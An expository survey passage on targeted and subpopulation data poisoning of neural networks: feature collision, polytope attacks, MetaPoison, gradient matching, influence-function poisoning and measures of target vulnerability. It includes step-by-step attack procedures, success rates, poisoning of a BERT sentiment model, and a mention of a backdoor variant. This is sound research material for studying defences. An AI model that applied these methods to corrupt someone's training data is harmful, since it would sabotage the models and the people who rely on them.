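A single poison failed. In one example, the target was an airplane and the poison was an altered image of a frog, with nearly the same features as the target before retraining. After retraining, the poison was back among the frogs and the target was still among the airplanes. The last layer's boundary had barely moved, but the earlier layers had changed. The two images look quite different in pixels, and their features had matched only because of flaws in the old extractor. Retraining corrected those flaws because that was a way to fit the poison's label.

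The remedy was to give the poison and target something in common that retraining could not easily remove. Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target, which they called a watermark, into each base image:

new base = γt + (1 − γ)b, with γ = 0.3.

They did this with 50 different base images, about 0.1% of the training set, and then ran the collision procedure on each. To resist the attack, the network would have to learn features that separate the target from 50 varied images that all contain a trace of it. In successful attacks, retraining instead moved the target into the base class along with the poisons. The last layer's decision boundary again barely moved, so the mechanism differs from the one in transfer learning.

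With 50 poisons, about 60% of attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. For airplanes and frogs, the success rate was 53% on random targets and 70% on the 50 airplanes that the clean network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. Using more poisons raised the success rate, and a fainter watermark (20% opacity) lowered it.

Shafahi and colleagues tested each ingredient of the attack by repeatedly attacking one airplane and leaving out one ingredient at a time. The attack failed without the watermark, without the collision step, and when all 50 poisons came from the same base image. The watermark was clearly important, but one airplane is weak evidence, and the test doesn't show how many percentage points the watermark adds in general.

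It also makes the term "clean-label" harder to defend. Shafahi and colleagues concede that the poisoned frog images do not always look clean, but argue that a labeller who has not seen the target would probably accept them. Schwarzschild and colleagues, however, show a poisoned cat image that is no longer recognisable as a cat. They attribute this to the penalty in the objective, which discourages visible changes but does not limit them.

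Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the 50-poison attack and got a higher success rate than the original, 92%. It dropped to 51% when the victim's training included random flips and crops of the images, which is standard practice. It dropped to 7% when they left training alone and showed the model a mirror image of the target. The target set in this attack really is one exact image, and the attack does not carry over even to a trivially different picture of the same object. (Aghakhani and colleagues, whose work comes up below, later built poison from several views of an object.)

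According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), the effect of a successful attack gradually wears off if the victim later retrains the network's layers on new clean data.

### When the attacker does not know the extractor

Two extractors give the same image different features, even if they have the same design and were trained on the same photographs. If an attacker has to guess the victim's extractor and makes p and t collide in a surrogate model, the two images can still be far apart in the victim's feature space.

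The attacker can try to make the poison and the target collide in many surrogate extractors at once. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* and ran into two problems. First, each surrogate adds hundreds or thousands of numbers that the poison has to match, and the easiest way to match them all is to make the target visible in the poison image. In one case, photographs of hooks acquired a visible fish tail. Second, the collisions often failed to carry over to a new extractor.

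Their alternative, Convex Polytope, uses several poison images that surround the target in feature space without being close to it. The target's features should be a weighted average of the poisons' features:

f(t) = c₁f(p₁) + … + c_k f(p_k), where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1.

The set of all such averages is the convex polytope that has the poisons at its corners. A linear classifier's score for a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores. So if the target is in the polytope and the classifier gives every poison a positive score for "ship", the target's score is positive too. For example, if two poisons have features (0, 3) and (4, 1) and score 0.2 and 1.0, a target halfway between them at (2, 2) scores 0.6, although it is more than two units from either. With many classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the ship score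 and each other class's score. Zhu and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the target is outside the polytope, some linear classifier labels all the poisons "ship" and the target something else.

The attacker searches for poison images and weights that bring the target's features as close as possible to a weighted average of the poison images' features in every surrogate. The weights can differ between surrogates. The attacker repeatedly finds the best weights for the current images, takes one gradient step on the images, and cuts back any pixel change that exceeds the limit.

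Zhu and colleagues tried to make CIFAR-10 classifiers label a frog as a ship. Each victim model had its last layer trained on 500 images, five of them poisoned ships. The attacker had 18 surrogate models of six designs. Six of the eight victims shared a design with some of the surrogates but had different weights, and the other two had new designs. Over 50 target frogs, feature collision across all the surrogates succeeded no more than half the time against any victim, while Convex Polytope succeeded about half the time or more against most.

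Convex Polytope almost never worked when the victims retrained all their layers. Zhu and colleagues then made the poisons surround the target in the features of several layers at once, and the success rate rose above 60% against victims with the same design as a surrogate. GoogLeNet, which is built quite differently from the surrogates, was still difficult to attack.

### Putting the target in the middle

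Once the target is inside the polytope, the Convex Polytope objective is zero, and moving the target further in gains the attacker nothing. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that the target therefore tends to stop just inside the edge, where a small difference between the surrogate and the victim's extractor can push it out. They fixed all the weights at 1/k, so that the attacker minimises the distance between the target and the plain average of the poisons:

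‖f(t) − (f(p₁) + … + f(p_k))/k‖²,

scaled and summed over the surrogates as before. This keeps the target near the centre. (Zhu and colleagues had written that equal weights turn their objective into feature collision. That isn't right, because collision requires every poison to be near the target, and equal weights require only that their average is.)

Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the computation. Computing five poisons over 4,000 rounds took 1,002 minutes with Convex Polytope and 47 minutes with Bullseye Polytope.

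In the frog-and-ship test, success improved by about 7 percentage points when victims trained only the last layer and by about 27 points when they retrained everything. Both figures are for a version that averages features over three random variations of each surrogate. To check whether centring caused the improvement, Aghakhani and colleagues also fixed the weights at nine unequal settings. The more even settings generally did better, which supports their explanation.

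The geometric guarantee depends on the trained classifier giving the poisons their assigned label, which it often fails to do. With five poisons, victim models classified only 84% of them as ships. Aghakhani and colleagues found that attacks mostly failed when the victim's training data included clean frogs very close to the target. Increasing the number of poisons from three to ten raised the success rate from 28% to 58%, even though the target was generally no better centred among them. The extra poisons outnumbered the nearby frogs, much as the poison points in the worked example had to outnumber the clean points with the same features.

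These transfer results depend on the attacker knowing which images the victim's extractor was trained on, because the surrogates were trained on the same ones. When the surrogates and the extractor had no training images in common, the success rates of both polytope attacks fell to between 20% and 25%, and centring hardly helped.

The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues restricted the attacker further. The attacker had one extractor instead of 18 surrogates and could change each pixel by at most 8 steps instead of about 25. The poison budget stayed at 1% on CIFAR-10, and the victim trained only the last layer. The table shows success rates over 100 trials per test. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Aghakhani and colleagues added the column for an extractor of the same design with different weights.

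| Attack | CIFAR-10, extractor known | CIFAR-10, same design, different weights | CIFAR-10, other designs | TinyImageNet, extractor known | TinyImageNet, other designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 6% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 10% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

Bullseye Polytope is by far the strongest of the three attacks when the attacker knows the feature extractor. All three are weak otherwise, and knowing the extractor's architecture but not its weights helps little.

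Researchers now use these attacks mainly as baselines, and recent reruns agree that Bullseye Polytope is stronger than feature collision. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker the extractor and 500 poisons on CIFAR-10. Feature collision succeeded in 15% to 35% of trials, depending on the pixel limit, and Bullseye Polytope in 95% to 100%. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed how much such averages depend on the choice of target. They ranked images by how confidently clean models classified them correctly during training. Feature collision succeeded 1.2% of the time on the hardest targets and 28.4% on the easiest, compared with 49.8% and 94.7% for Bullseye Polytope.

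Feature collision is still in use. *DRL-CLBA* (2026), an attack on speech classifiers, makes poisoned samples match recordings that carry a trigger in feature space, which turns the method into a backdoor attack.

None of the three image attacks works well when the victim trains a network from random weights, because there is no existing feature extractor to exploit. In the same benchmark, their success rates in this setting were between 0.7% and 2.3% on CIFAR-10, although Bullseye Polytope reached 44% on TinyImageNet.

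## One image and a network trained from scratch: gradient matching

When the victim trains the whole network from random weights, the attacker has to work out how the poison will affect every training step.

In principle the attacker can do this with calculus. A network learns in many small steps. Each step computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of images (its derivatives with respect to the parameters) and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. Applying the chain rule through all these steps gives the derivative of the final loss on the target with respect to every pixel of every poison image, so he can adjust the pixels, retrain and repeat.

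### Why the exact gradient is so expensive

Applying the chain rule backwards from the last training step requires the intermediate results of all the earlier steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, estimate that storing these results would take terabytes even for a toy network that classifies handwritten digits. Muñoz-González and colleagues saved memory by running training in reverse to recover the earlier parameters. But ordinary gradient descent is not exactly reversible, and rounding errors interfere with the recovery.

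Engstrom and colleagues found an exact method that needs less memory. They save the parameters at a few points during training and rerun the steps in between when the calculation needs the parameters from those steps. For 10,000 training steps, this can require storing about 40 copies of the parameters and running the training five times. The gradients from standard training were often infinite or unhelpful, because the trained model responds too erratically to small changes in the data. They therefore also changed the network and how it is trained so that the model responds more smoothly.

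With both changes, they altered 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and cut accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had only lowered it to 91%. The same poison still cut accuracy by about ten points in a network with standard training.

Exact gradients can therefore now be computed, but this attack is indiscriminate, and each adjustment of the poison takes several training runs. An exact gradient is also specific to one set of starting weights and one order of the data, which a targeted attacker usually doesn't know. The attacks below all approximate the gradient instead.

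### Influence functions: one small change to a trained model

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) used this technique from robust statistics to attack image classifiers.

Training has found parameters θ at which the average training loss is lowest, so its gradient there is zero. If an example z now gets a small extra weight ε, its own gradient pushes the parameters away from θ. They settle where the curvature of the training loss balances the push:

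change in θ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ; z).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on the target t gives the effect on the target:

change in ℓ(θ; t) ≈ −ε · ∇ℓ(θ; t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ; z).

To alter a training image z, an attacker differentiates this again with respect to the image's pixels. The result shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss on the target.

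The factor H⁻¹ makes the same push move the weights further in directions where the training loss is nearly flat. In the earlier example with two features, the clean data never use s, so only the penalty constrains w2. The curvature is 2,020 along w1 and 20 along w2, so the same push moves w2 about a hundred times as far. The formula predicts that one poison point will raise the target's score by 0.201, and the actual increase is 0.183. If every further point had the same effect, as the formula assumes, five points would flip the target, but it takes ten. The estimate is reliable only while the model changes little, and a successful attack may need to change it a lot.

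For a network with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang never write it out. They multiply H by a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient, and repeat this until they have a good approximation of H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ; t). They can use the same result for every training image.

They tested the attack on the dog-and-fish task that Shafahi and colleagues later used for feature collision. For each of the 591 test images that the clean model classified correctly, they altered training images in small steps, retraining the last layer after each step. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the model's prediction for 57% of the targets. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

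The changes were too small to survive rounding to ordinary 8-bit pixel values. This made them invisible, but saving the poison as a normal image file would erase them, so the attacker would have to supply images in a more precise format. The changes worked because they moved the image's features much further than its pixels. Ambiguous images made the best poison. One training photograph contained both a dog and a fish, and altering it flipped the model's predictions on 16 of 30 photographs of the same dog.

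The formula assumes a convex loss, which a deep network trained from scratch doesn't have. Its training may also stop before reaching a minimum. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss, but on a network with only 2,616 parameters. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that the estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deeper ones. The accuracy of the estimates also varies a lot between test inputs, which is a problem for an attacker with a single target.

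Influence functions have since come back into use for poisoning. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) uses approximations that scale to larger models. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, subtly editing 0.2% of the training data could work about as well as inserting explicit poison examples.

### MetaPoison: looking two training steps ahead

Another approach is to keep the chain rule and apply it to only a few steps of training. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, used two steps, where full training in their setting takes roughly 100,000. From some current parameters θ₀, they compute

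θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇ℓ(θ₀; D and P),

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇ℓ(θ₁; D and P),

where α is the size of a training step. They then change the poison images a little in the direction that most reduces the loss on the target, with the attacker's label, at θ₂.

Huang and colleagues cite a proof that, under mild conditions, the error from cutting the calculation short shrinks exponentially as the number of steps grows. But rounding errors accumulate with every step, so a longer calculation can make the gradient less accurate. In their tests, looking one step ahead produced less effective poison, while two to nine steps all worked about equally well.

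They had more trouble with the victim's unknown starting weights. Poison made with one surrogate model was tailored to that network at that stage of its training, but failed on new networks. They therefore used 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training, and averaged the target's loss over all of them. After every change to the poison, each surrogate trained for one more epoch (a pass through the data), and any that had finished training started again from new random weights.

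The resulting poison works through small effects that add up over many training steps. In one test, Huang and colleagues tracked the surrogates' average loss on the target two steps after the poison entered training. The loss fell, but never far enough to change the target's predicted label. Victim models that trained on the same poison from start to finish did misclassify the target.

Huang and colleagues tested MetaPoison on CIFAR-10 by poisoning 1% of the training set, or 500 images. They changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps and also shifted the colours slightly. For each pair of classes, they attacked ten target images and trained six victim networks from scratch on each poison set. Success rates were between 40% and 90% across all the network designs and class pairs they tried. With 0.5% of the training set poisoned, MetaPoison also succeeded more than 15% of the time against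 Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose users can't see the network design or training method.

MetaPoison works directly from the loss on the target, so the poison doesn't have to come from the class the attacker wants the model to output. In one variant, the attacker poisons images from the target's own class to push the target out of it. With a generous 10% poison budget, this worked against 100% of victim models when the target was a bird and 95% when it was an airplane. Huang and colleagues suggest that someone could use altered photographs of himself to keep a face recognition system from identifying him later. When they instead tried to cause errors on ordinary images in general, the poison raised the error rate by only a few percentage points.

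The main drawback is the amount of computation. The attacker has to train and maintain 24 networks, and each look ahead uses clean data as well as poison. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimate that one attack takes roughly as much computation as 8,900 epochs of ordinary training. For ImageNet, which has over a million training images, they estimate more than 500 days on one graphics processor.

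### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues started from the crude attack of adding the target image to the training data with the attacker's label. Each time the network trained on that image, the gradient would move the parameters towards giving the target that label. A clean-label attacker can't add the mislabelled image, but can alter other images so that their gradients point in the same direction.

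Let a be the attacker's label. Write h = ∇ℓ(θ; t, a) for the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce, and g_P for the sum of the gradients of the poison images with their own, correct labels. The attacker minimises

B = 1 − (h · g_P) / (‖h‖ ‖g_P‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. B does not depend on the gradients' lengths, which vary greatly during training. When Geiping and colleagues matched lengths as well, the success rate fell from 91% to 61%, although matching lengths worked better on very narrow networks.

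The attack has the following steps:

1. Train a surrogate model on clean data, or download one, and keep its parameters θ fixed.
2. Choose training images from the class a, and add a random change to each within the permitted limit per pixel.
3. Shift, crop or flip each image at random, as the victim's training program is likely to do. Compute B, adjust the pixels to reduce it, and cut back any change that exceeds the limit. Repeat this 250 times.
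4. Start again from new random changes, eight times in all, and keep the poison set with the lowest B.

The attacker does not simulate later training steps and computes gradients only for the target and the poison images. Once he has a trained model, he therefore needs neither a large set of surrogates nor the rest of the victim's data. Unlike feature collision, gradient matching accounts for the parameters in every layer.

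### Why aligned gradients should work, and what the proof leaves out

Suppose the victim takes a training step of size α against the gradient g of the whole training loss, and let h be the gradient of the attacker's loss. If the step is small, the attacker's loss changes by about −α(g · h), so normal training reduces the attacker's loss whenever the angle φ between g and h is less than 90 degrees.

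With a larger step, h itself may change along the way. If L is a limit on how fast h can change as the parameters move, the attacker's loss after the step is at most

old loss − α‖g‖‖h‖ cos φ + ½α²L‖g‖².

The attacker's loss is certain to fall if αL < 2 cos φ · ‖h‖/‖g‖, so weakly aligned gradients are enough if the steps are small. Geiping and colleagues prove a similar condition with a different constant. (Their printed proposition inverts the ratio of lengths, but the proof has it right.) They also prove that if cos φ stays above some fixed positive number from some point in training onwards, and the steps stay small enough, h shrinks to zero, which leaves no direction in which the attacker's loss can fall.

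The proof requires the gradients to be aligned at almost every point the victim's network passes through, whatever its starting weights. Geiping and colleagues call this the strongest assumption in their argument. The attack aligns the gradients at only one point, the parameters of the surrogate, so the argument becomes a heuristic here. In addition, the attacker controls only g_P, the gradient of the poison, while the victim follows g, the gradient of all the training data, at least 99% of which is clean. Even if h reaches zero, the attacker's loss may have stopped at a level where the target still gets its true label.

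We therefore need experiments to check whether the alignment carries over. Geiping and colleagues trained one network on clean data and one on poisoned data, and measured the average cosine between g and h in each epoch. It was positive for both networks early on. It then turned negative in the clean network, so that ordinary training worked against the attacker, but stayed positive to the end in the poisoned one. This is good evidence that the attack works for the reason given, although it comes from very few networks.

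### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For most CIFAR-10 experiments, Geiping and colleagues randomly chose ten combinations of a target image, the label the attacker wants the model to give it, and the images to poison. They then trained eight victim networks from scratch on each poisoned training set.

With a 1% budget and a limit of 16 brightness steps per pixel, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time. When Geiping and colleagues replaced only the objective in their procedure, the success rate was 3.75% with Bullseye Polytope's objective and 1.25% with feature collision's. Clean accuracy stayed at about 92%.

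Without the random shifts and flips in step 3, the attack always worked on victims that trained on unmodified images, but only 32.5% of the time on victims that used random crops and flips. Adding them raised the success rate against the second group to 91%.

The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, on which the feature-space attacks mostly failed against networks trained from scratch, has a tighter limit of 8 steps per pixel. Gradient matching with one ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18, 36% against MobileNet-V2 and 8% against VGG11, an older design. Using six surrogates, two of each design, raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%.

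On ImageNet, the attacker can download a trained surrogate, and the whole attack took less than four hours of GPU time. With a budget of 0.05% and a limit of 8 steps, it made a new ResNet-18 misclassify the target 80% of the time. This was the first targeted poisoning of networks trained from scratch on the full dataset. The 80% figure is rough because Geiping and colleagues trained only one victim for each of about ten targets. They also tried one ImageNet attack on Cloud AutoML, with larger changes to the pixels. The attacker's label came first in one of five runs and was among the top five labels in all of them.

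Adding targets made the attack much weaker. With the budget held at 1%, the average success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. Raising the budget to 1% per target helped only partly, giving 65% for four targets and 31% for six. The targets were random images of the same class with little else in common, so poison that helped with one did little for the others.

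Gradient matching remains a standard attack for testing defences. Han and colleagues, for example, use it alongside feature collision and Bullseye Polytope.

### How much depends on the target

Huang and colleagues had already noticed that success varied greatly among airplanes and depended more on the particular image than on the two classes involved. Xu and colleagues measured this variation on a much larger scale in the 2026 revision of their study. They used gradient matching to attack each of the first 100 test images of the class "plane" in CIFAR-10, once for each of the nine possible wrong labels. For each of these 900 attacks, they trained eight victims from scratch on data with 1% poison.

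The average success rate was 78.94%, but results varied widely between attacks: 58.67% of them worked on all eight victims, while 17.44% worked on less than 40% of the victims. Chance differences between training runs can't explain this spread. If every attack had a 78.94% chance of working on each victim, about 15% of attacks would work on all eight and only about 1% would work on less than 40%.

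Xu and colleagues proposed several ways to predict which targets are vulnerable without carrying out an attack. Their main measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of correct predictions that clean models make for an image over the course of training. With M networks, each trained for N epochs from different starting weights,

EPA = (1/MN) · (the number of times a network gives the image its true label at the end of an epoch).

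For CIFAR-10, each image's EPA is an average of 4,000 predictions, from 100 networks over 40 epochs. An image that networks classify correctly almost from the start of training should be hard to make them misclassify, while one whose predicted label keeps changing is probably already near a decision boundary. Among three pictures of cars, networks gave the attacker's label to the one with an EPA of 0.9988 in 22% of trials, the one with 0.68 in 90%, and the one with 0.03 in 99%.

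The final model's confidence in the true label is not a good substitute for EPA. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 47% of the time against a group of planes with an average EPA of 0.9955 and a confidence of 99.85%. They succeeded 90% of the time against a group with a lower EPA, 0.925, and a higher confidence, 99.99%.

EPA gives a target the same value whichever label the attacker wants. Two further measures depend on the label. The poisoning distance δ is the size of the smallest single step that makes a clean model give the target t the label a:

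δ = the smallest η > 0 for which the parameters θ − η∇ℓ(θ; t, a) give t the label a.

It needs only a trained model, and computing it for all nine wrong labels takes 1.3 seconds.

The budget lower bound τ starts from the parameters w that this step produces. For training to come to rest at w, the gradients of the poison must cancel those of the clean data. A single poison example can contribute only a limited amount to this, so cancelling a large clean gradient takes many of them. A theorem by Lu, Kamath and Yu turns this into a minimum share of poison:

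τ = max{0, (w · g_D) / W((c − 1)/e)}.

Here g_D is the average gradient of the clean data at w, c is the number of classes, and W is Lambert's function, defined by W(x)·e^W(x) = x. For ten classes the denominator is about 1.1. Despite its name, τ applies only to reaching the particular parameters w. Other parameters that also misclassify the target may require less poison, so τ is not a lower bound on the poison needed to flip the target.

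### Easy and hard targets

To test EPA, Xu and colleagues attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each CIFAR-10 class. They again used every wrong label and eight victims each. For planes, the average success rate was 47.28% on the high-EPA images and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones.

The second figure may be somewhat inflated, because clean models usually misclassify the images with the lowest EPA. In 1,135 of the experiment's 9,000 combinations of image and label, a clean model already gave the attacker's label. Xu and colleagues excluded these combinations when they tested δ and τ, but don't mention doing so for the EPA comparison. The success rate on high-EPA images doesn't have this problem, and it is well below the overall average.

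The contrast also depends on the budget. The table gives success rates for images of dogs, which are easy to poison at 1%.

| Poison budget | Images altered | High EPA | Low EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 96% | 99% |
| 0.75% | 375 | 96% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 125 | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 26% | 66% |

At a budget of 1% the two groups look alike, and someone who tested only at that budget would conclude that every dog is vulnerable. The groups differ at smaller budgets, and adding poison doesn't always remove the difference. In a separate test on ten high-EPA images from CIFAR-10, the success rate rose from 64% at a budget of 1% to a peak of 78% at 2%, and was 73% at 5%. For ten low-EPA images, it was still 70% at a budget of 0.1%.

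EPA is better at separating extremes than at ranking typical images. Across 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511. The measures that depend on the label separate images further within the high-EPA and low-EPA groups, but they are sometimes wrong. For horses, the label that was easiest to induce had a larger average δ and a larger average τ than the hardest one, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues predicted.

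On TinyImageNet, EPA failed to predict which images were easier to poison. With a budget of 0.05% and one choice of wrong label, gradient matching succeeded in 66% of attempts against high-EPA images, 84% against medium-EPA images and 25% against low-EPA images. The order was the same with another wrong label. The images that networks found hardest to classify were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues suspect that, with only 500 images per class, the networks had not learned the dataset well enough for their predictions during training to be informative. That seems plausible, but they did not test it, and the number of targets was small. So far, there is good evidence for EPA only on CIFAR-10.

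### What the average hides

When the target set contains thousands of inputs, the share that get the attacker's label is close to what the attacker is trying to maximise. With one target per attack, the average success rate combines many different attacks, each with its own objective. An average of 79% doesn't help an attacker whose one target photograph is among those on which the attack nearly always fails.

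The average also combines differences between targets with chance differences between training runs. A success rate of 50% could mean that every target flips for half of all victims, or that half the targets flip for every victim and the rest never flip. Distinguishing these cases requires several victims per target, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The ImageNet experiments of Geiping and colleagues used one victim per target, so they can't distinguish them.

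Xu and colleagues recommend that researchers report success rates on the hardest targets, which they regard as the worst case. Hard targets are the worst case for the attacker, so low success on them shows how far an attack method is from working on any image. It doesn't show that a defender is safe if the attacker can choose the target. An attacker who needs to get just one of a thousand prohibited items past a luggage scanner, no matter which, will pick an easy one, and δ could help him choose the label as well. The defender then needs to know the success rate on the easiest targets, and Xu and colleagues accordingly advise defenders to protect low-EPA images first. If the attacker needs to get one specific item through, success rates for average, easiest or hardest targets don't measure the risk for that item. The only direct test is to attack that item and train several victim models.

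## Groups of inputs: subpopulations and new views of one object

In the image attacks described so far, the attacker had the exact photograph that the model would later classify. Often he knows only what kind of input he wants to attack, such as faces of people over 60 or photographs of a particular car. T is then a group, and the attacker has only a sample of it. The poison has to work on members he has never seen.

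Only the attacker's half of the bilevel problem changes. Instead of averaging the loss over a fixed list of inputs, he wants to

choose P to minimise E[ℓ(θ(P); x, a)],

where x is a random member of the group, a is the attacker's label, and E is the average over all members, weighted by how often they occur. He can't compute this average, so he uses the average over his sample, and researchers have to test the attack on other members of the group.

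### Choosing and poisoning a subpopulation

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studied groups whose members are close to each other by some measure of distance. The function F(x) is 1 if x belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. Target damage is the rise in the model's error rate on test inputs with F(x) = 1, compared with a model trained without poison. Collateral damage is the corresponding rise on test inputs with F(x) = 0. The attacker wants high target damage and low collateral damage. Target damage is error-generic because any wrong label counts.

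An attack has one target if F selects a single input, and it is indiscriminate if F selects every input. Jagielski and colleagues therefore place subpopulation attacks between the two. *Fragile Giants* (2024) likewise uses "targeted" only for attacks on known points. By the definition used here, however, an attack on a subpopulation is targeted poisoning with a larger T. The subpopulation's members occur naturally, so the attacker doesn't have to add a trigger to them.

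The attacker in these experiments can add training examples but can't change existing ones. He doesn't know the victim's training data or parameters, but he has a separate dataset from the same source, and in most tests he knows the network's design.

The attacker can choose the group in two ways. With FeatureMatch, he picks inputs by known attributes, such as race and age bracket. With ClusterMatch, he trains a surrogate model on his own data, uses it to turn each input into features, and sorts the inputs into 100 groups with a standard clustering algorithm. These clusters need not match any category that people use. For example, one cluster of faces was mostly older white men. Clusters based on the network's last layer were much easier to attack than clusters based on raw pixels. On CIFAR-10, average target damage in the five worst-hit groups was 32.7% for last-layer clusters and 18.7%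 for raw-pixel clusters.

The simplest attack is label flipping, which is not a clean-label attack. The attacker takes members of the group from his own data, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the training set. He adds α times as many examples as the victim's training data already has from the group, so with α = 1 the group has as many poison examples as clean ones.

Jagielski and colleagues tested label flipping on four datasets. The victim models were trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, 7,000 UTKFace faces (to classify gender), 12,500 IMDB film reviews (to classify as positive or negative), or UCI Adult census records (to predict whether someone earns over $50,000). The table shows averages over the five worst-hit clusters. VGG-16 is an image network and BERT is a language model, both already trained on other data.

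| Data and model | Members in training data | Target damage, α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Collateral damage, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 121 | 16.3% | 32.7% | 48.0% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, all layers retrained | 181 | 29.4% | 61.6% | 62.7% | 1.3% |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, last layer only | 48 | 9.4% | 13.2% | 33.5% | 0.3% |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, all layers retrained | 38 | 24.4% | 38.5% | 43.2% | 2.9% |
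| UCI Adult, small network | 45 | 19.1% | 34.3% | 36.7% | 1.4% |
| IMDB, BERT, last layers only | 171 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 6.1% | −0.3% |
| IMDB, BERT, all layers retrained | 136 | 3.5% | 12.9% | 30.3% | 0.5% |

These attacks poison only a small fraction of the training set. In the second row, about 180 mislabelled images among 25,000 were enough to make the model fail on most unseen members of the group. Retraining all of a network's layers made it more vulnerable than retraining only the last ones, perhaps because a fully retrained network can learn a separate rule for a small group.

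These results are for the most vulnerable groups, which Jagielski and colleagues identified by measuring the damage. Picking the worst five out of many tends to select groups where the damage was high partly by chance, especially when the groups are small. A UTKFace group with 38 training faces probably has only about 33 test faces. An attacker who had to choose a group in advance would do worse on average.

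Collateral damage also looks smaller than it is, because it applies to many more inputs than the damage inside the group. In the second row, the group makes up about 0.7% of the data. Among 10,000 test images, the attack would cause about 45 extra errors inside the group and about 130 outside it. Some of the errors outside may be ordinary variation between training runs, and on IMDB, accuracy outside the group rose slightly in one test. But the figures don't support the claim that the attack affects only the group.

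### Optimising the poison for a group

For images, the attacker can also adjust the pixels of the mislabelled examples. Jagielski and colleagues extended the influence-function attack of Koh and Liang from single targets to groups. They also tried a cheaper version that leaves out the Hessian. It chooses poison to maximise

∇ℓ(θ; T′, a) · ∇ℓ(θ; P),

where T′ is the attacker's sample of the group. This is nearly the objective of gradient matching, except that it does not divide by the gradients' lengths. (The paper describes the aim as raising the loss on T′, but the signs in its formula are right only if the examples in T′ carry the attacker's label.)

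On ten UTKFace groups, with only the last layer retrained and α = 1, average target damage was 8.4% for label flipping, 15.5% for the faster version and 38.6% for influence functions. The influence attack took 5.4 hours on average and the faster version about 40 seconds. When the victim retrained every layer, the faster version did less damage than label flipping (18.2% against 23.5%), and influence functions would have taken more than a day per attack.

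### Why some groups resist

As in the worked example with two features, the attacker has to outweigh the group's clean examples in the training data. Suppose a learner sorts inputs into k groups and gives each group the majority label of its training examples. To change a group's label, the attacker must add one more mislabelled example than the group has correctly labelled ones. The smallest group contains at most n/k of the n clean examples, so the attacker can always flip some group's label with about n/k poison examples. Jagielski and colleagues prove a result of this kind and use it to argue that no purely automatic defence can protect such a learner, since no one can tell from the data which half of the labels is false.

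Neural networks don't work exactly like this. If they did, adding half as many poison examples as clean ones (α = 0.5) would flip no members of a group, and adding twice as many (α = 2) would flip all of them. In the experiments, α = 0.5 flipped some members, and α = 2 never brought a group's accuracy down to zero. The networks evidently still distinguish between members of the same group.

Jagielski and colleagues expect a group near the decision boundary, where the model has low confidence, to be easier to attack, much as individual images with unstable predictions were easier to poison. The group must also be separable from other inputs. If similar inputs outside the group have the same correct label, clean training examples of them counteract the poison, or the model misclassifies them too. This probably explains why ClusterMatch usually beat FeatureMatch. On UTKFace, with the last layer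 retrained and α = 2, the five worst-hit groups suffered average target damage of 33.5% with clusters and 19.2% with groups defined by race and age. The network may not represent people of the same race and age similarly.

An attacker who wants to target a particular group can't always choose an easy one. With α = 2, accuracy on Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% in the census data. On UTKFace, accuracy fell by 15.2 percentage points for white people aged 30 to 45, and from 100% to 60% for people over 60 in the category that includes Latino and Middle Eastern faces. Accuracy on that last group fell by the same 40 points at all three budgets, which suggests that it had very few test images.

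Vulnerability still varies widely between subpopulations under stronger attacks. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports this result from tests on many subpopulations of the census data, using attacks that can change both the features and the labels of the poison.

The attacker also needs to know how the victim's network represents the inputs. When Jagielski and colleagues formed the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network, ResNet-50, average target damage in the five worst-hit groups at α = 1 dropped from 61.6% to 15.7%.

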